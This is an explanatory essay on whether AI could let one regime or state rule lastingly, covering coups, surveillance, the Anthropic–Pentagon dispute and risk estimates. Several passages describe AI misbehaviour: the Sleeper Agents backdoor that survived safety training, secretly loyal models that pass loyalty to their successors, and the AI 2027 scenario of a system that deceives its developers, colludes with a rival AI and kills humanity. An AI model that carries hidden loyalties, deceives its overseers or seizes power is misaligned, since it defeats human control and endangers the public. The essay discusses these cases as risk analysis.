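A ruler who hands his police and army to AI needs to know that it will obey him, and present methods cannot guarantee this. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained language models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour. An engineer could in principle hide a loyalty to someone else in the ruler's AI in the same way, and the ruler might learn of it only during a coup.

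A regime with no rivals could take decades to test its AI, have different systems check each other, and keep human soldiers until it was satisfied. But it would first have to reach that position, and an intelligence explosion lasting only months would leave it little time for testing. If the state lost control of the AI, it would no longer control any regime that lasted.

Even perfectly obedient AI would have to obey somebody, and officials would fight over whom. In 2019, Nursultan Nazarbayev gave up the presidency of Kazakhstan to a successor he had chosen, but kept much of his power as head of the security council. As Kendall-Taylor and Frantz recount, the successor used mass protests in January 2022 to push him out and arrest his allies. Dictators often avoid naming an heir because they fear this. If one set of passwords controlled every weapon, whoever took the passwords would gain control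 of the whole arsenal at once, so AI might make coups rarer but more rewarding.

The ruler could instead instruct the AI to follow fixed rules of succession and ignore anyone who broke them. Keeping the power to change the rules would let him correct mistakes, but a rival could trick or threaten him into using it. Rules that nobody can amend would last longest, but a ruler who likes power may be reluctant to accept them.

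### Bad information and hidden rivals

People who fear their rulers tend not to tell them the truth. Caplan notes that Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade, and that people in totalitarian regimes avoid reporting looming disasters because doing so sounds disloyal. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz find that long-serving dictators surround themselves with "yes men" and make mistakes. During China's Great Leap Forward, local officials exaggerated their harvests, the state took grain that people needed to eat, and about 30 million people died.

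AI could give a ruler some of the information that frightened officials hide. For example, satellites can estimate a harvest without relying on officials' reports. People's opinions would be harder to find out, because people who know a machine is listening learn to say what is safe. If the regime's engineers are also afraid, they may train the AI to report what the ruler wants to hear. Yet bad information is more likely to cause great suffering than to end the regime. Mao stayed in power after the Great Leap Forward famine, and a world government would have no rival state to invade it.

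Hidden rivals are a more serious threat to the regime's survival. Caplan thinks modern communications make it very unlikely that the first country to make an AI breakthrough could monopolise it long enough to remake world politics. A leader that won within months might prove him wrong, and could then ban everyone else's projects. But the ban would become harder to enforce if AI could be built with fewer chips. If the number needed to train a given model halved every year, a project that needs 750 chips today would need only one after ten years. The leader could stay ahead by continuing to improve its own AI, but it would then give up the stagnation that makes Caplan's world government so stable. If it stopped, rivals would have time to catch up, so to be safe it would have to control nearly every computer in the world.

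### Decades, centuries and permanence

Some causes of failure are hard to foresee, including epidemics, natural disasters and discoveries that nobody thought to ban. Even a small risk adds up over a long time. If a regime has the same chance h of falling each year, its chance of lasting T years is (1 − h)^T.

| Yearly risk of falling | Lasts 30 years | Lasts 300 years | Lasts 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
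| 5% | 21% | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 1% | 74% | 5% | almost 0 |
| 0.1% | 97% | 74% | almost 0 |
| 0.01% | 99.7% | 97% | 37% |

Geddes and colleagues' data contain 4,587 yearly observations of the 280 regimes. Even if every regime had fallen by 2010, the average risk of falling would have been about 6% a year. Many were still in power, so the true figure was lower.

Repressive rule can last for decades without new technology. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz found that, since 1992, dictators who were at least 65 and had already governed for 20 years ruled for a median of 30 years in total. The Kim family has ruled North Korea since 1948. Obedient machines and early detection of dissent would make such long reigns more common, even if rival states stayed independent. Dominating other countries for decades is harder, because rivals can arm themselves and the leading state's own citizens may tire of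 the effort. It still seems plausible if the leading state starts with overwhelming superiority.

To last for centuries, the regime would have to survive many changes of leader and keep anyone else from catching up, which better policing alone would not ensure. Caplan's argument about world government supports the view that it could last that long, provided that it controls every country and can keep reformers out of the leadership. But he sees only a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will appear within the next thousand years and last for another thousand.

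Only the argument in *AGI and Lock-in* supports rule that is effectively permanent. Such rule would need everything that rule for centuries would need, along with AI that correctly understands the founders' goals and can defend itself against anything that happens later. If the regime's yearly risk of falling stayed constant, it would eventually fall, so that risk would have to keep shrinking as the regime removed one threat after another. If the risk started at 1% a year and halved every century, the regime would have about a 63% chance of falling in its first century, a 23% chance of falling later, and a 13% chance of never falling.

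The regime's first years would therefore matter most, and that is also when its AI would be least reliable and its opponents most numerous. According to 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a regime that tried to make its rule permanent would probably face serious technical problems and resistance from its own citizens and the rest of the world.

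## Whether it matters which state wins

Some people argue that democracies must lead in AI because AI could give one state overwhelming power, and it would be better for a democracy to have that power. One prominent advocate, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, makes this case in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. His company would profit from some of the policies he recommends, such as tighter chip controls on its Chinese competitors, but this does not make the argument wrong.

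### The case for a democratic lead

Amodei argues that advanced AI would let one country overpower others. He imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", with perhaps 50 million members who are each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner and think ten times as fast as ordinary people. A later essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing marines from the Second World War. Amodei is less confident than Fearon that nuclear weapons would protect the weaker side, because AI might manipulate the people who operate them. It might also take over a country gradually, through surveillance and propaganda, so that there was never an obvious moment to threaten a nuclear response.

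His second premise is that rulers would no longer need many people to carry out repression. Amodei names four tools that could replace those people. Swarms of armed drones could defeat armies and follow every citizen. AI surveillance could break into computers, read everyone's messages and list the people who disagree with the government, including those who have never said so. Personalised propaganda could shape someone's opinions over years. AI could also advise a ruler on strategy, including how to combine the other three tools.

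The evidence for AI surveillance is stronger than the evidence for AI brainwashing. Chinese police already use AI surveillance, and it seems to reduce unrest. But the claim that AI could brainwash most people into any ideology rests largely on reports of users who became delusional or fell in love with chatbots. Those cases show that AI can strongly affect some people, but not that it could control a population.

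Amodei's third premise is that only comparable AI could defend against these tools. He fears that whoever is ahead when an intelligence explosion begins may be impossible to catch. His fourth premise is that China is the most dangerous candidate, since it combines advanced AI, an autocratic government and an existing surveillance state. He ranks democracies with advanced AI second, autocracies that merely host large data centres third, and AI companies fourth.

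Anthropic wants the United States and its allies to have an AI lead of 12 to 24 months over China by 2028. It proposes stopping chip smuggling and the renting of chips abroad, punishing distillation, and helping American companies sell AI around the world. The lower end of the range looks attainable, because IFP's estimate implies that the United States would already be about 13 months ahead without distillation. A two-year lead would require more than ending distillation, such as AI that speeds up its own development or a growing advantage in compute.

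The lead is supposed to give democracies time to write the rules for AI and a stronger position in negotiations with China. Anthropic also thinks American developers are more careful. In 2025, only three of China's 13 top AI companies published any results from safety evaluations. In CAISI's tests, one of DeepSeek's models complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests that used a common trick for getting around safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. This is a reason to prefer an American winner even for someone who distrusts both governments, although a race can make careful companies less careful.

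A lead of 12 to 24 months would not free anyone in China, because a government can repress its own people with AI that is two years old. Amodei acknowledges that even a balance of power could leave the world divided into autocratic blocs. He hopes a dominant coalition of democracies could contain autocracies and limit their abuses. He also wants democracies to use their intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". If this worked, the coalition would be exercising power over people outside its borders.

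### Which limits protect whom

Amodei would let democracies use AI for national defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries. He completely rules out domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda. Autonomous weapons and strategic advice are harder cases for him, because democracies may need them against an invader. His main worry about the weapons is that a handful of people could operate an army of drones without anyone else's cooperation.

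In his later essay, Amodei proposes laws to enforce these limits. Autonomous weapons would have to respond to court orders, and a judge or legal panel might be able to switch them off. The government could not use them inside the United States or buy Americans' personal data in bulk. Anyone facing legal action by the government would have a right to AI at least as good as the government's.

Almost all of these laws would protect only people in the winning country. For everyone else, Amodei proposes a coalition whose members would share chips, defend each other, reject AI-powered repression and keep full authority over their own affairs. He has also suggested treating some large-scale AI surveillance as a crime against humanity. That would protect foreigners if anyone could enforce it, but no court has ever tried the leaders of a state stronger than all others combined.

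Democracies have often treated foreigners much worse than their own citizens. Between 1832 and 1928, Britain extended the vote from a small minority to nearly all of its adults while ruling India, whose people had no say in electing the Parliament that governed them. In 2008, the US Congress allowed intelligence agencies to collect the messages of foreigners abroad without individual warrants, but did not let them target Americans in this way.

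Foreigners who cannot vote in a stronger state can sometimes still win protection from it if they have something it wants. The European Union's highest court struck down two agreements on sending personal data to the United States, in 2015 and 2020, because of American surveillance. In 2022, the United States created a new body to review Europeans' complaints, partly because American companies needed the data. A state that could get the data anyway and did not need European customers would have had little reason to create such a body.

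A democratic winner would still be better in some ways for the people it dominated. Journalists could report what it did to them, and its voters might object. Many Americans turned against the war in Vietnam, and British public opinion helped to end the empire. But voters often object to a policy because it kills their soldiers or costs them money. If drones did the fighting and AI did the administration, dominating other countries could involve so few soldiers' deaths and so little money that voters would ignore it.

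Power over foreigners can also weaken democracy at home. In 1958, French army officers and settlers who wanted to keep Algeria seized power there and threatened Paris, and the crisis brought down the Fourth Republic. This is not inevitable, since Britain's democracy grew stronger while it had an empire. But British troops stationed in India could not be used in London at the same time, whereas a surveillance system that can read every message in Brazil needs few changes to read every message in Boston too. Citizens would therefore depend more on the laws that stop their government from using it on them.

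### A takeover from inside

A democracy that gains the lead might stop being a democracy soon afterwards. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought describe three ways a small group could use AI to seize power.

A president could gradually replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are openly loyal to him. Each replacement might look like a sensible way to save money, but together they would remove the people who could refuse an illegal order.

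An executive or engineer at an AI company could also give AI a secret loyalty, by training a model to serve him while it appeared to serve its customers. If that model helped to build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them, and the army might eventually put one of them in charge of its weapons. Hubinger's experiments with sleeper agents showed that hidden behaviour can survive safety training, which supports part of this scenario.

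The third is exclusive access to the most powerful AI. Suppose a few people at one company or government agency controlled the best model and enough compute to run millions of copies. They could use it to plan a coup, hack the armed forces or design new weapons, while everyone who might stop them had only weaker AI.

Nobody has yet staged a coup like this, and today's AI cannot replace an army. But the danger grows with the lead that Amodei wants. If American AI is two years ahead of China's and one company is well ahead of its American competitors, nobody outside that company has anything comparable. Secrecy makes it harder for China to steal the model, but also harder for Congress, the courts and other companies to know what its owners are doing with it. The Forethought researchers therefore recommend giving several institutions access to the most advanced capabilities, checking models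 for hidden loyalties, and training them to refuse to help with a coup.

### Anthropic against the Pentagon

In late 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon began arguing over how the military could use the company's AI model, Claude. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Their terms of use allowed them to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were only contractual, because Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude and had no technical way to stop it.

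The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and AI surveillance. It said Claude was not reliable enough for such warfare, and it thought the law had not caught up with AI surveillance. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, points out that the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI could assemble them into a picture of anybody's life.

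On 24 February 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to change its mind. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, a law that can force companies to supply the government. Amodei replied that the threats contradicted each other, because the first implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the second implied that it was essential.

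Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth then told all military contractors to stop doing any business with the company, including non-military business. He formally designated it a supply chain risk on 3 March, under two laws. The next day, the official whose memo had justified the designation emailed Amodei a new draft contract and wrote that they were "very close".

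Anthropic sued in two courts, and they reached different conclusions. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had illegally punished the company for criticising it and had given it no chance to respond first. She also found that the first of the two laws was about sabotage by an adversary, and that Anthropic was not an adversary. She accepted that the Pentagon could buy its AI from whomever it liked.

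On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the second law by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority did not think this law required a bad motive. The majority considered it reasonable for the Pentagon to worry that Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation. It also found that the government had acted because Anthropic rejected a contract term, not because of the company's public statements about AI safety, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*.

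In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the government since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can keep Anthropic's products out of its contracts, but Lin's injunction blocks the broader measures.

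The case gives some support to the view that democracies are safer winners. A company defied the president in public, sued his government, and won a ruling against the broadest punishments imposed on it. A Chinese company that tried this with the People's Liberation Army would have very little chance. But the ruling took six months, nearly as long as the present American lead over China. A company's refusal also cannot restrain a government for long if its competitors are willing to take its place. Hegseth had told Anthropic that other suppliers had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break, so the Pentagon did not have to wait for the ruling.

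The Pentagon also had a reasonable argument. Voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company, and Amodei himself counts AI companies among the possible threats to democracy. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from a think tank close to Trump, argues that the military cannot plan with confidence if a supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its technology. The dispute shows that the two sides disagreed about whether existing law gave enough protection, not that the Pentagon intended to spy on Americans en masse. If existing law is inadequate, Congress could pass a better one that binds both the Pentagon and every supplier.

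The appeals ruling could make one defence against coups harder to build. The Forethought researchers want models that refuse to help overthrow the constitution, which requires models that can refuse orders. According to Mondaq, the majority thought Anthropic's training of Claude could constrain military operations even if the company could not access the model afterwards. The court did not consider orders to help with a coup, but a company that wants to sell to the Pentagon now has a reason to train its models to refuse less often.

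Neither side asked for a limit on watching foreigners. Amodei wrote that Anthropic supports using AI for lawful foreign intelligence, and the prohibition on mass surveillance covered only Americans. Even if Anthropic had won everything it asked for, its terms would not have prevented global monitoring.

### Beijing and the countries in between

Chinese officials reject the idea that any one country or alliance should control AI. The Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi Jinping announced in October 2023, opposes technological monopolies, unilateral coercion, and exclusive groups that hold back other countries' AI. It also says that states should not use AI to interfere in each other's internal affairs. In March 2025, Foreign Minister Wang Yi said that technology should be shared and should not be used to build an iron curtain. That July, Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become an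 exclusive game for a few countries and companies, and proposed a global organisation for AI cooperation.

Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister who now works at Tsinghua University, said at a meeting in Paris in February 2025 that worsening relations between China and the United States were making it harder for them to manage the risks of AI together. She is less concerned that the wrong country might win than that the contest prevents cooperation both countries need.

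These statements serve China's interests, since a country that is behind benefits when the leader shares. They also fit badly with China's conduct. Its hackers have broken into foreign telephone networks, and it wants to monitor some minority-language speakers who live abroad. But Chinese leaders have reason to fear American dominance even if they are insincere. Amodei's essay openly recommends weakening autocracies from within and suggests that autocracy may become an unacceptable form of government once AI is powerful enough. A Communist Party official who read it could reasonably conclude that the party would not survive an American victory.

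Most other countries seem reluctant to choose between the United States and China. In March 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted an American resolution on safe AI, and in July it adopted a Chinese one on helping poorer countries develop AI. Both passed without a vote, and each had more than 100 co-sponsors. Supporting a non-binding resolution is easy, so this is only weak evidence of what governments would do under pressure. But leaders have said similar things elsewhere. At the BRICS summit in July 2025, Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, said that AI must not become the privilege of a few countries or a tool of manipulation for billionaires.

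American allies have doubts too. In January 2026, the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, said at Davos that Canada was working with other democracies on AI so that it would not have to choose between "hegemons and hyperscalers", meaning dominant states and giant cloud companies. Canada is the kind of country that Amodei wants in his coalition. Yet the June 2026 order meant to keep Anthropic's newest models from adversaries also cut off Canadians, which makes Canada's fear easy to understand.

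How much it matters which state wins depends on where a person lives. It would matter enormously to most people in Taiwan, because a Chinese victory would probably end their self-government. An official in Cuba or Iran might reasonably fear the United States more than China. Someone in Kenya or Indonesia might care mainly about whether the winner lets them use its AI, and whether they can complain if it treats them unfairly. They might benefit more from having a second supplier they could switch to than from having a democratic one.

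### A democratic winner that polices only AI

The case for a democratic winner is strongest if the winner uses its power very sparingly. Suppose the United States gained a decisive lead and monitored the rest of the world only to stop dangerous AI, as in a stricter version of Aschenbrenner's nonproliferation regime. It would watch data centres and chips, ignore political speech, and let every country choose its own government. Many people, including many who dislike the United States, would accept this if otherwise anyone could build an AI that might escape human control or help terrorists start a pandemic.

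The first difficulty is keeping the monitoring narrow. If dangerous AI came to need far fewer chips, inspectors who had started with data centres would have to monitor homes and offices to enforce the same rule. The monitoring would spread even if no official were corrupt or ambitious, and it would end up close to Bostrom's panopticon.

The winner would also decide which AI counted as dangerous. Amodei wants a US regulator that could block a model only because of cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, or automated research that makes these risks worse, with safeguards against political favouritism. An American company that thought the regulator was unfair could go to court, but a foreign company might not have that right. In her ruling on Anthropic, Lin noted that the first supply chain law omits the usual hearing, presumably because most hostile adversaries are foreigners without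 a constitutional right to one. A Brazilian laboratory that the United States wrongly accused could also have no right to a hearing. It would be hard to tell a safety rule from one that protected American companies from competition.

Elections make the problem worse in one respect, because a good government cannot promise how its successors will behave. Suppose, for illustration, that each election has a 10% chance of producing a government that would use the monitoring system to punish its critics abroad. Over ten elections, the chance of getting at least one such government is about 65%. Voters could remove it at the next election, but only if it had not used the system to stay in office.

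The United States could reduce these dangers by giving up some control. Inspectors from many countries could run the monitoring, under rules that also applied to American companies. An independent court could hear complaints from anyone, and the whole system could expire unless its members renewed it. This would be much better than rule by one government. But a state with a decisive lead could withdraw at any time, so the other countries would depend on its goodwill. They would be safer if they agreed on the rules while they still had enough AI, chips or weapons of their own to deter the leading state from breaking them.

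## How likely these scenarios are judged to be

No state has used AI to rule the world, so nobody can calculate the risk from past cases. Published estimates of the chance of lasting totalitarian rule range from 1 in 30,000 to 1 in 20. Some of that spread comes from disagreement about AI and politics, but much of it comes from people estimating the chances of different events.

### Individual estimates

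The oldest of these figures is Bryan Caplan's estimate of a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand years. The estimate includes regimes that owe nothing to AI, but excludes a regime that rules only half the world or rules all of it for only 900 years. If such a government were equally likely to emerge in any century, 5% over a thousand years would mean about 0.5% per century.

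Caplan admitted that his answer involved guesswork. In a post on Econlib (2008), he added that anyone who feared for their own future after reading his chapter was taking him too seriously. According to figures reproduced by 80,000 Hours, he would lower his estimate to 0.1% if the number of independent countries did not fall during the next thousand years, and raise it to 25% if the number fell to one. If those were the only two possibilities, his overall 5% would imply about a 20% chance of a single world government. This is only a rough inference, because the number could also fall without reaching one. Still, his estimate depends heavily on whether countries merge. One of his main worries was that exaggerated fear of other disasters would persuade countries to unite, which could happen without anyone winning an AI race.

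For roughly the next century, 80,000 Hours estimated a 25% chance of technology making permanent rule possible, a 25% chance of somebody then trying to achieve it, and a 5% chance of that attempt succeeding. Multiplying these gives 0.3%. 80,000 Hours' *Why Orwell would hate AI* (2024) puts the chance at "much less than 1%".

These numbers depend heavily on uncertain inputs. *David Althaus's Shortform*, a series of posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the 80,000 Hours estimate as about 1 in 30,000. The present figure is about 90 times higher, so the organisation seems to have revised it since. Dividing each of the three inputs by four and a half would reduce the present figure to the earlier one, and it is hard to see how anyone could be sure that a would-be permanent dictator has a 5% chance of success rather than a 1% chance.

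Althaus thinks there may be a more than 1% chance that a totalitarian or fanatical regime will control a substantial part of humanity's future indefinitely, though he says he has not thought much about the number. He agrees that such a regime is very unlikely to control all or even most of it. He writes that autocracies produce perhaps 20% to 25% of the world's output and often cooperate, so they might survive alongside freer countries.

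Nobody in this group estimated the chance that one state will use a lead in AI to monitor and punish the rest of the world. Such a regime is at least as likely to last 30 years as to last a thousand, because any regime that lasts a thousand years has also lasted 30. People who would be alarmed by a few decades of foreign rule therefore cannot treat Caplan's 5% for a thousand-year regime as an upper limit.

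### Expert surveys

In late 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. It asked them how much concern each of 11 scenarios deserved over the next 30 years. For authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations, 73% chose "substantial" or "extreme" concern, compared with 86% for the spread of false information, such as deepfakes.

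The 73% figure measures concern rather than probability. Somebody can be extremely concerned about a 2% chance of dictatorship and only mildly concerned about a near-certain rise in spam. The question was also about rulers controlling their own people, which China already does in Xinjiang. The figure therefore shows that AI researchers take domestic repression seriously, but it is very little evidence of whether they expect one state to control everyone else.

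Rendall and colleagues report that more than half of the participants in the same survey saw at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. This finding bears more directly on the first premise. Such rapid progress could widen a small lead, but it could also happen in several countries at once.

AI Impacts ran a newer edition of its survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, reports that 1,580 researchers gave usable answers. Their median probability that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier. The mean was 18.3%, because a minority gave very high answers. Respondents may have disagreed about whether a global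 surveillance regime counts as humanity losing power, since some people would still be in charge, so neither number should be treated as the chance of such a regime.

The wording of a question can change the answer by decades. Researchers in the newer edition gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When AI Impacts asked about automating every occupation, the year was 2098. The questions differ slightly, but a 56-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled view.

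Survey results also depend on who answers. Only 10% of the people AI Impacts contacted replied, and Portfolio notes that the sample probably includes too few researchers from frontier companies, which publish less than they used to. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that surveys of AI researchers may include too many people who are optimistic about their field. AI expertise also doesn't give researchers special insight into how governments would use the technology.

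In late 2025, researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland surveyed 272 experts about 24 risks over three rounds, using the Delphi method. Participants rate each risk anonymously, read each other's reasoning, and revise their answers, as IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* explains. The experts put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 at 18% for AI-driven concentration of power and 16.6% for an AI arms race, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Could Create Catastrophic Risks By 2030*. The estimate for concentration of power stayed above 10% even when the experts assumed that governments and companies took cost-effective precautions.

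These percentages cover much more than the feared outcome, because the researchers defined a catastrophe broadly. Their definition included more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things such as democracy or privacy. World output is more than $100 trillion a year, so $100 billion is less than a thousandth of it. An AI company that abused a monopoly could cause that much damage without helping any state to rule another.

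The individual risks cannot be added together because the categories overlap. A single cyberattack during an arms race, for example, might count under several. The experts judged 18 of the 24 risks more than 10% likely to be catastrophic, and adding those up would give a total above 180%. GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) reports that the researchers warned against combining them.

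*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a Forecasting Research Institute survey conducted in May and June 2026, asked AI experts, members of the public, and "superforecasters" (people with excellent records in forecasting contests) about the future of democracy. The index it used currently classifies two of the world's ten largest economies, China and Russia, as authoritarian, and the median expert expected about the same number in 2040. But if AI matched or surpassed the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, the median expert saw a roughly 25% chance that at least two of the other eight would become authoritarian, and a 5% chance that at least three would.

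This is useful evidence about whether a democratic winner would stay democratic, although the experts did not say which countries would change. The forecast is also hard to check because it is conditional. If AI progresses more slowly than the forecast assumes, nobody will find out whether 25% was right, and forecasters who expect slow progress have little reason to think carefully about what would happen if it were faster.

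Foreign policy specialists are better placed to judge how states behave. Brandt and Segal, in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future*, report that most of those surveyed found it very uncertain who would have frontier AI in 2035. According to CFR's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, more than 60% thought that a government takeover of a frontier company, or a serious AI accident, would leave fewer actors with the technology. More than 65% thought that a major open-source release, or poorer countries pooling their compute, would spread it more widely. A government could deliberately cause some of these events, so the chance of a lasting lead depends partly on policy.

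### Simulation games

Games let researchers watch people make decisions instead of asking them to estimate probabilities. In *Intelligence Rising*, teams play the American and Chinese governments and leading AI companies. They invest in research, negotiate in public or in secret, and can spy on each other. Facilitators judge what happens, and use dice when the result is uncertain.

Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues reviewed 43 of these games in 2024, drawing on the facilitators' experience. Teams often raced, which made the game world less stable. They also reached international agreements, which then came under strain. Cybersecurity mattered a great deal because a team could lose its advantage to theft, and unexpected crises could change everyone's plans. Good outcomes almost always required cooperation between teams that had strong reasons to compete.

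In *Robot Insurgency*, one of RAND's exercises on AGI, players act as senior American officials responding to deadly cyberattacks. At first they do not know whether a foreign state, terrorists or an AI that nobody controls is responsible. The players' preferred response depended heavily on whom they blamed, but the technical evidence they needed was hard to get in time. A government might wrongly blame China and retaliate against it.

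The share of games that end in disaster depends on the designers' choices, so it can't be used as the probability of a real disaster. Designers decide where a game starts. Every game of *Robot Insurgency* includes a deadly attack because RAND wrote it into the scenario. Designers also choose the odds. Suppose a facilitator rolls a ten-sided die to decide whether superintelligence escapes control, and counts 1 to 4 as an escape. After 43 games, about 17 will have ended that way. Playing another thousand would only give a more precise estimate of the 40% chance the designer chose.

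The players' choices are more informative, because the designers do not control them directly. But players know that nobody will die and that the game will end the same day, so they may attack a nuclear power out of curiosity. They also lack the bureaucracies that slow real governments down and the months of intelligence that a real president would have. Games are useful for finding options and mistakes that analysts have overlooked. If several teams independently discover the same way to cheat on a treaty, its drafters should close the loophole, regardless of how likely cheating is.

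### Written scenarios

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a detailed story about a race between the United States and China. China steals a model from the leading American company, and the company then uses AI to speed up its research. In late 2027, the company's researchers find evidence that their best system is secretly working against them. A committee of company executives and government officials must decide whether to keep using it, knowing that China is only months behind. The story then splits into two endings.

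In the first scenario, the committee presses on. The AI designs a successor that is loyal to itself, and both it and its Chinese counterpart gain influence over their governments. The two AI systems make a deal that appears to secure peace. Around 2030, the AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons, so neither state ends up with power.

In the second ending, the committee slows down, abandons the suspect system, and builds safer ones. It also gathers most American compute in one project. The resulting superintelligence obeys the committee, so a handful of people hold enormous power. AI later helps protesters overthrow the Chinese Communist Party, and countries join a world government that is called the United Nations but is plainly under American control. This is close to a singleton, although its rulers are fairly benign. The writers say they do not endorse many of the choices made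 in this ending.

Vivid details can make a story seem more likely, even though each one makes it less likely. If a story contains 20 events, and each has a 90% chance of following from the earlier ones, the whole story has only a 12% chance of coming true. Professional forecasters make this mistake too. In 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of them how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the next year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would then break off relations. The second group gave a probability more than three times as high, even though every case that fits the second description also fits the first.

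*AI 2027* is better evidence about how its premises fit together than about when events will happen. In both endings, the American lead is short, espionage matters, and control of the AI decides who rules. A critic can challenge any of these steps, but showing that one date is wrong doesn't refute the rest of the reasoning, because the same events could happen a few years later.

*Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Sullivan and Feldman, 2026), a *Foreign Affairs* essay reposted by Kritik Bakış, compares eight possible worlds without choosing one. Jake Sullivan was President Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman built AI systems for the US government. Their eight worlds come from combining the answers to three questions: whether AI progress leads to superintelligence or stays uneven and levels off for a long time, whether breakthroughs are hard or easy to copy,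 and whether China is racing for the frontier.

| AI progress | Catching up | China | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | Hard | Racing | A struggle to arrive first |
| Superintelligence | Hard | Not racing | The United States stands alone |
| Superintelligence | Easy | Racing | Superintelligence spreads quickly |
| Superintelligence | Easy | Not racing | A brief American lead |
| Limited | Hard | Racing | A long contest in innovation |
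| Limited | Hard | Not racing | A comfortable American lead |
| Limited | Easy | Racing | A contest to spread AI abroad |
| Limited | Easy | Not racing | AI spreads like earlier technologies |

One-state rule is most plausible in the first two of the eight worlds, but that does not make it 25% likely. Nothing suggests that the worlds are equally probable, and a state could reach either of the first two without trying to rule anyone. Sullivan and Feldman say they are not forecasting. They want policymakers to choose the world they consider most likely, test each policy in it, and then check how badly the policy would do in the others. For example, spending heavily on a race makes much more sense if catching up is hard than if China can copy the result within months.

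The answers to the three questions also affect each other. Sullivan and Feldman expect China to start racing almost immediately if the United States reaches superintelligence, so the second world could quickly turn into the first. Their table leaves out whether anyone can control a superintelligence, though they suggest adding a question about whether it is beneficial or dangerous, which is essential for the surveillance scenario.

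### Multiplying the five premises

Another method is to give each of the five premises a probability and multiply the probabilities together. The inputs in this table are invented to show the arithmetic, so the results are not estimates.

| Premise | Higher input | Result so far | Lower input | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One state gains a large lead and keeps it | 0.5 | 50% | 0.1 | 10% |
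| The lead gives it power others cannot resist | 0.5 | 25% | 0.2 | 2% |
| It monitors people in other countries | 0.6 | 15% | 0.3 | 0.6% |
| It punishes what it finds | 0.7 | 10.5% | 0.4 | 0.24% |
| The arrangement lasts | 0.6 | 6.3% | 0.3 | 0.07% |

No input in the higher column is more than five times the matching input in the lower one, but the final result is nearly 90 times as large. Two people could therefore disagree moderately about every premise, and one would treat the danger as urgent while the other ignored it. Averaging their answers would give about 3%, which neither of them believes. Averaging survey answers can mislead in the same way because, as Amadori and colleagues show, experts belong to schools that disagree about whether AI can overturn the military balance at all.

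Each input must be the chance that its premise is true given that all the earlier ones are. In symbols, P(all five) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1, 2) × P(4 | 1, 2, 3) × P(5 | 1, 2, 3, 4), where the vertical line means "given". The fourth input, for example, is the chance that a state would punish foreigners if it already had irresistible power and was watching them. That could be far higher than the chance that a given state would do so today.

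Treating the premises as independent can give an answer that is far too low. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a fast intelligence explosion that people can control. If it happens, each premise has a 90% chance of being true, and if it doesn't, each has a 10% chance. Each premise then has a 26% chance overall, and multiplying five of those gives 0.12%. But the premises tend to be true together because they share a cause. The correct answer is about 12%, a hundred times higher, and nearly all of that probability comes from cases where the explosion happens.

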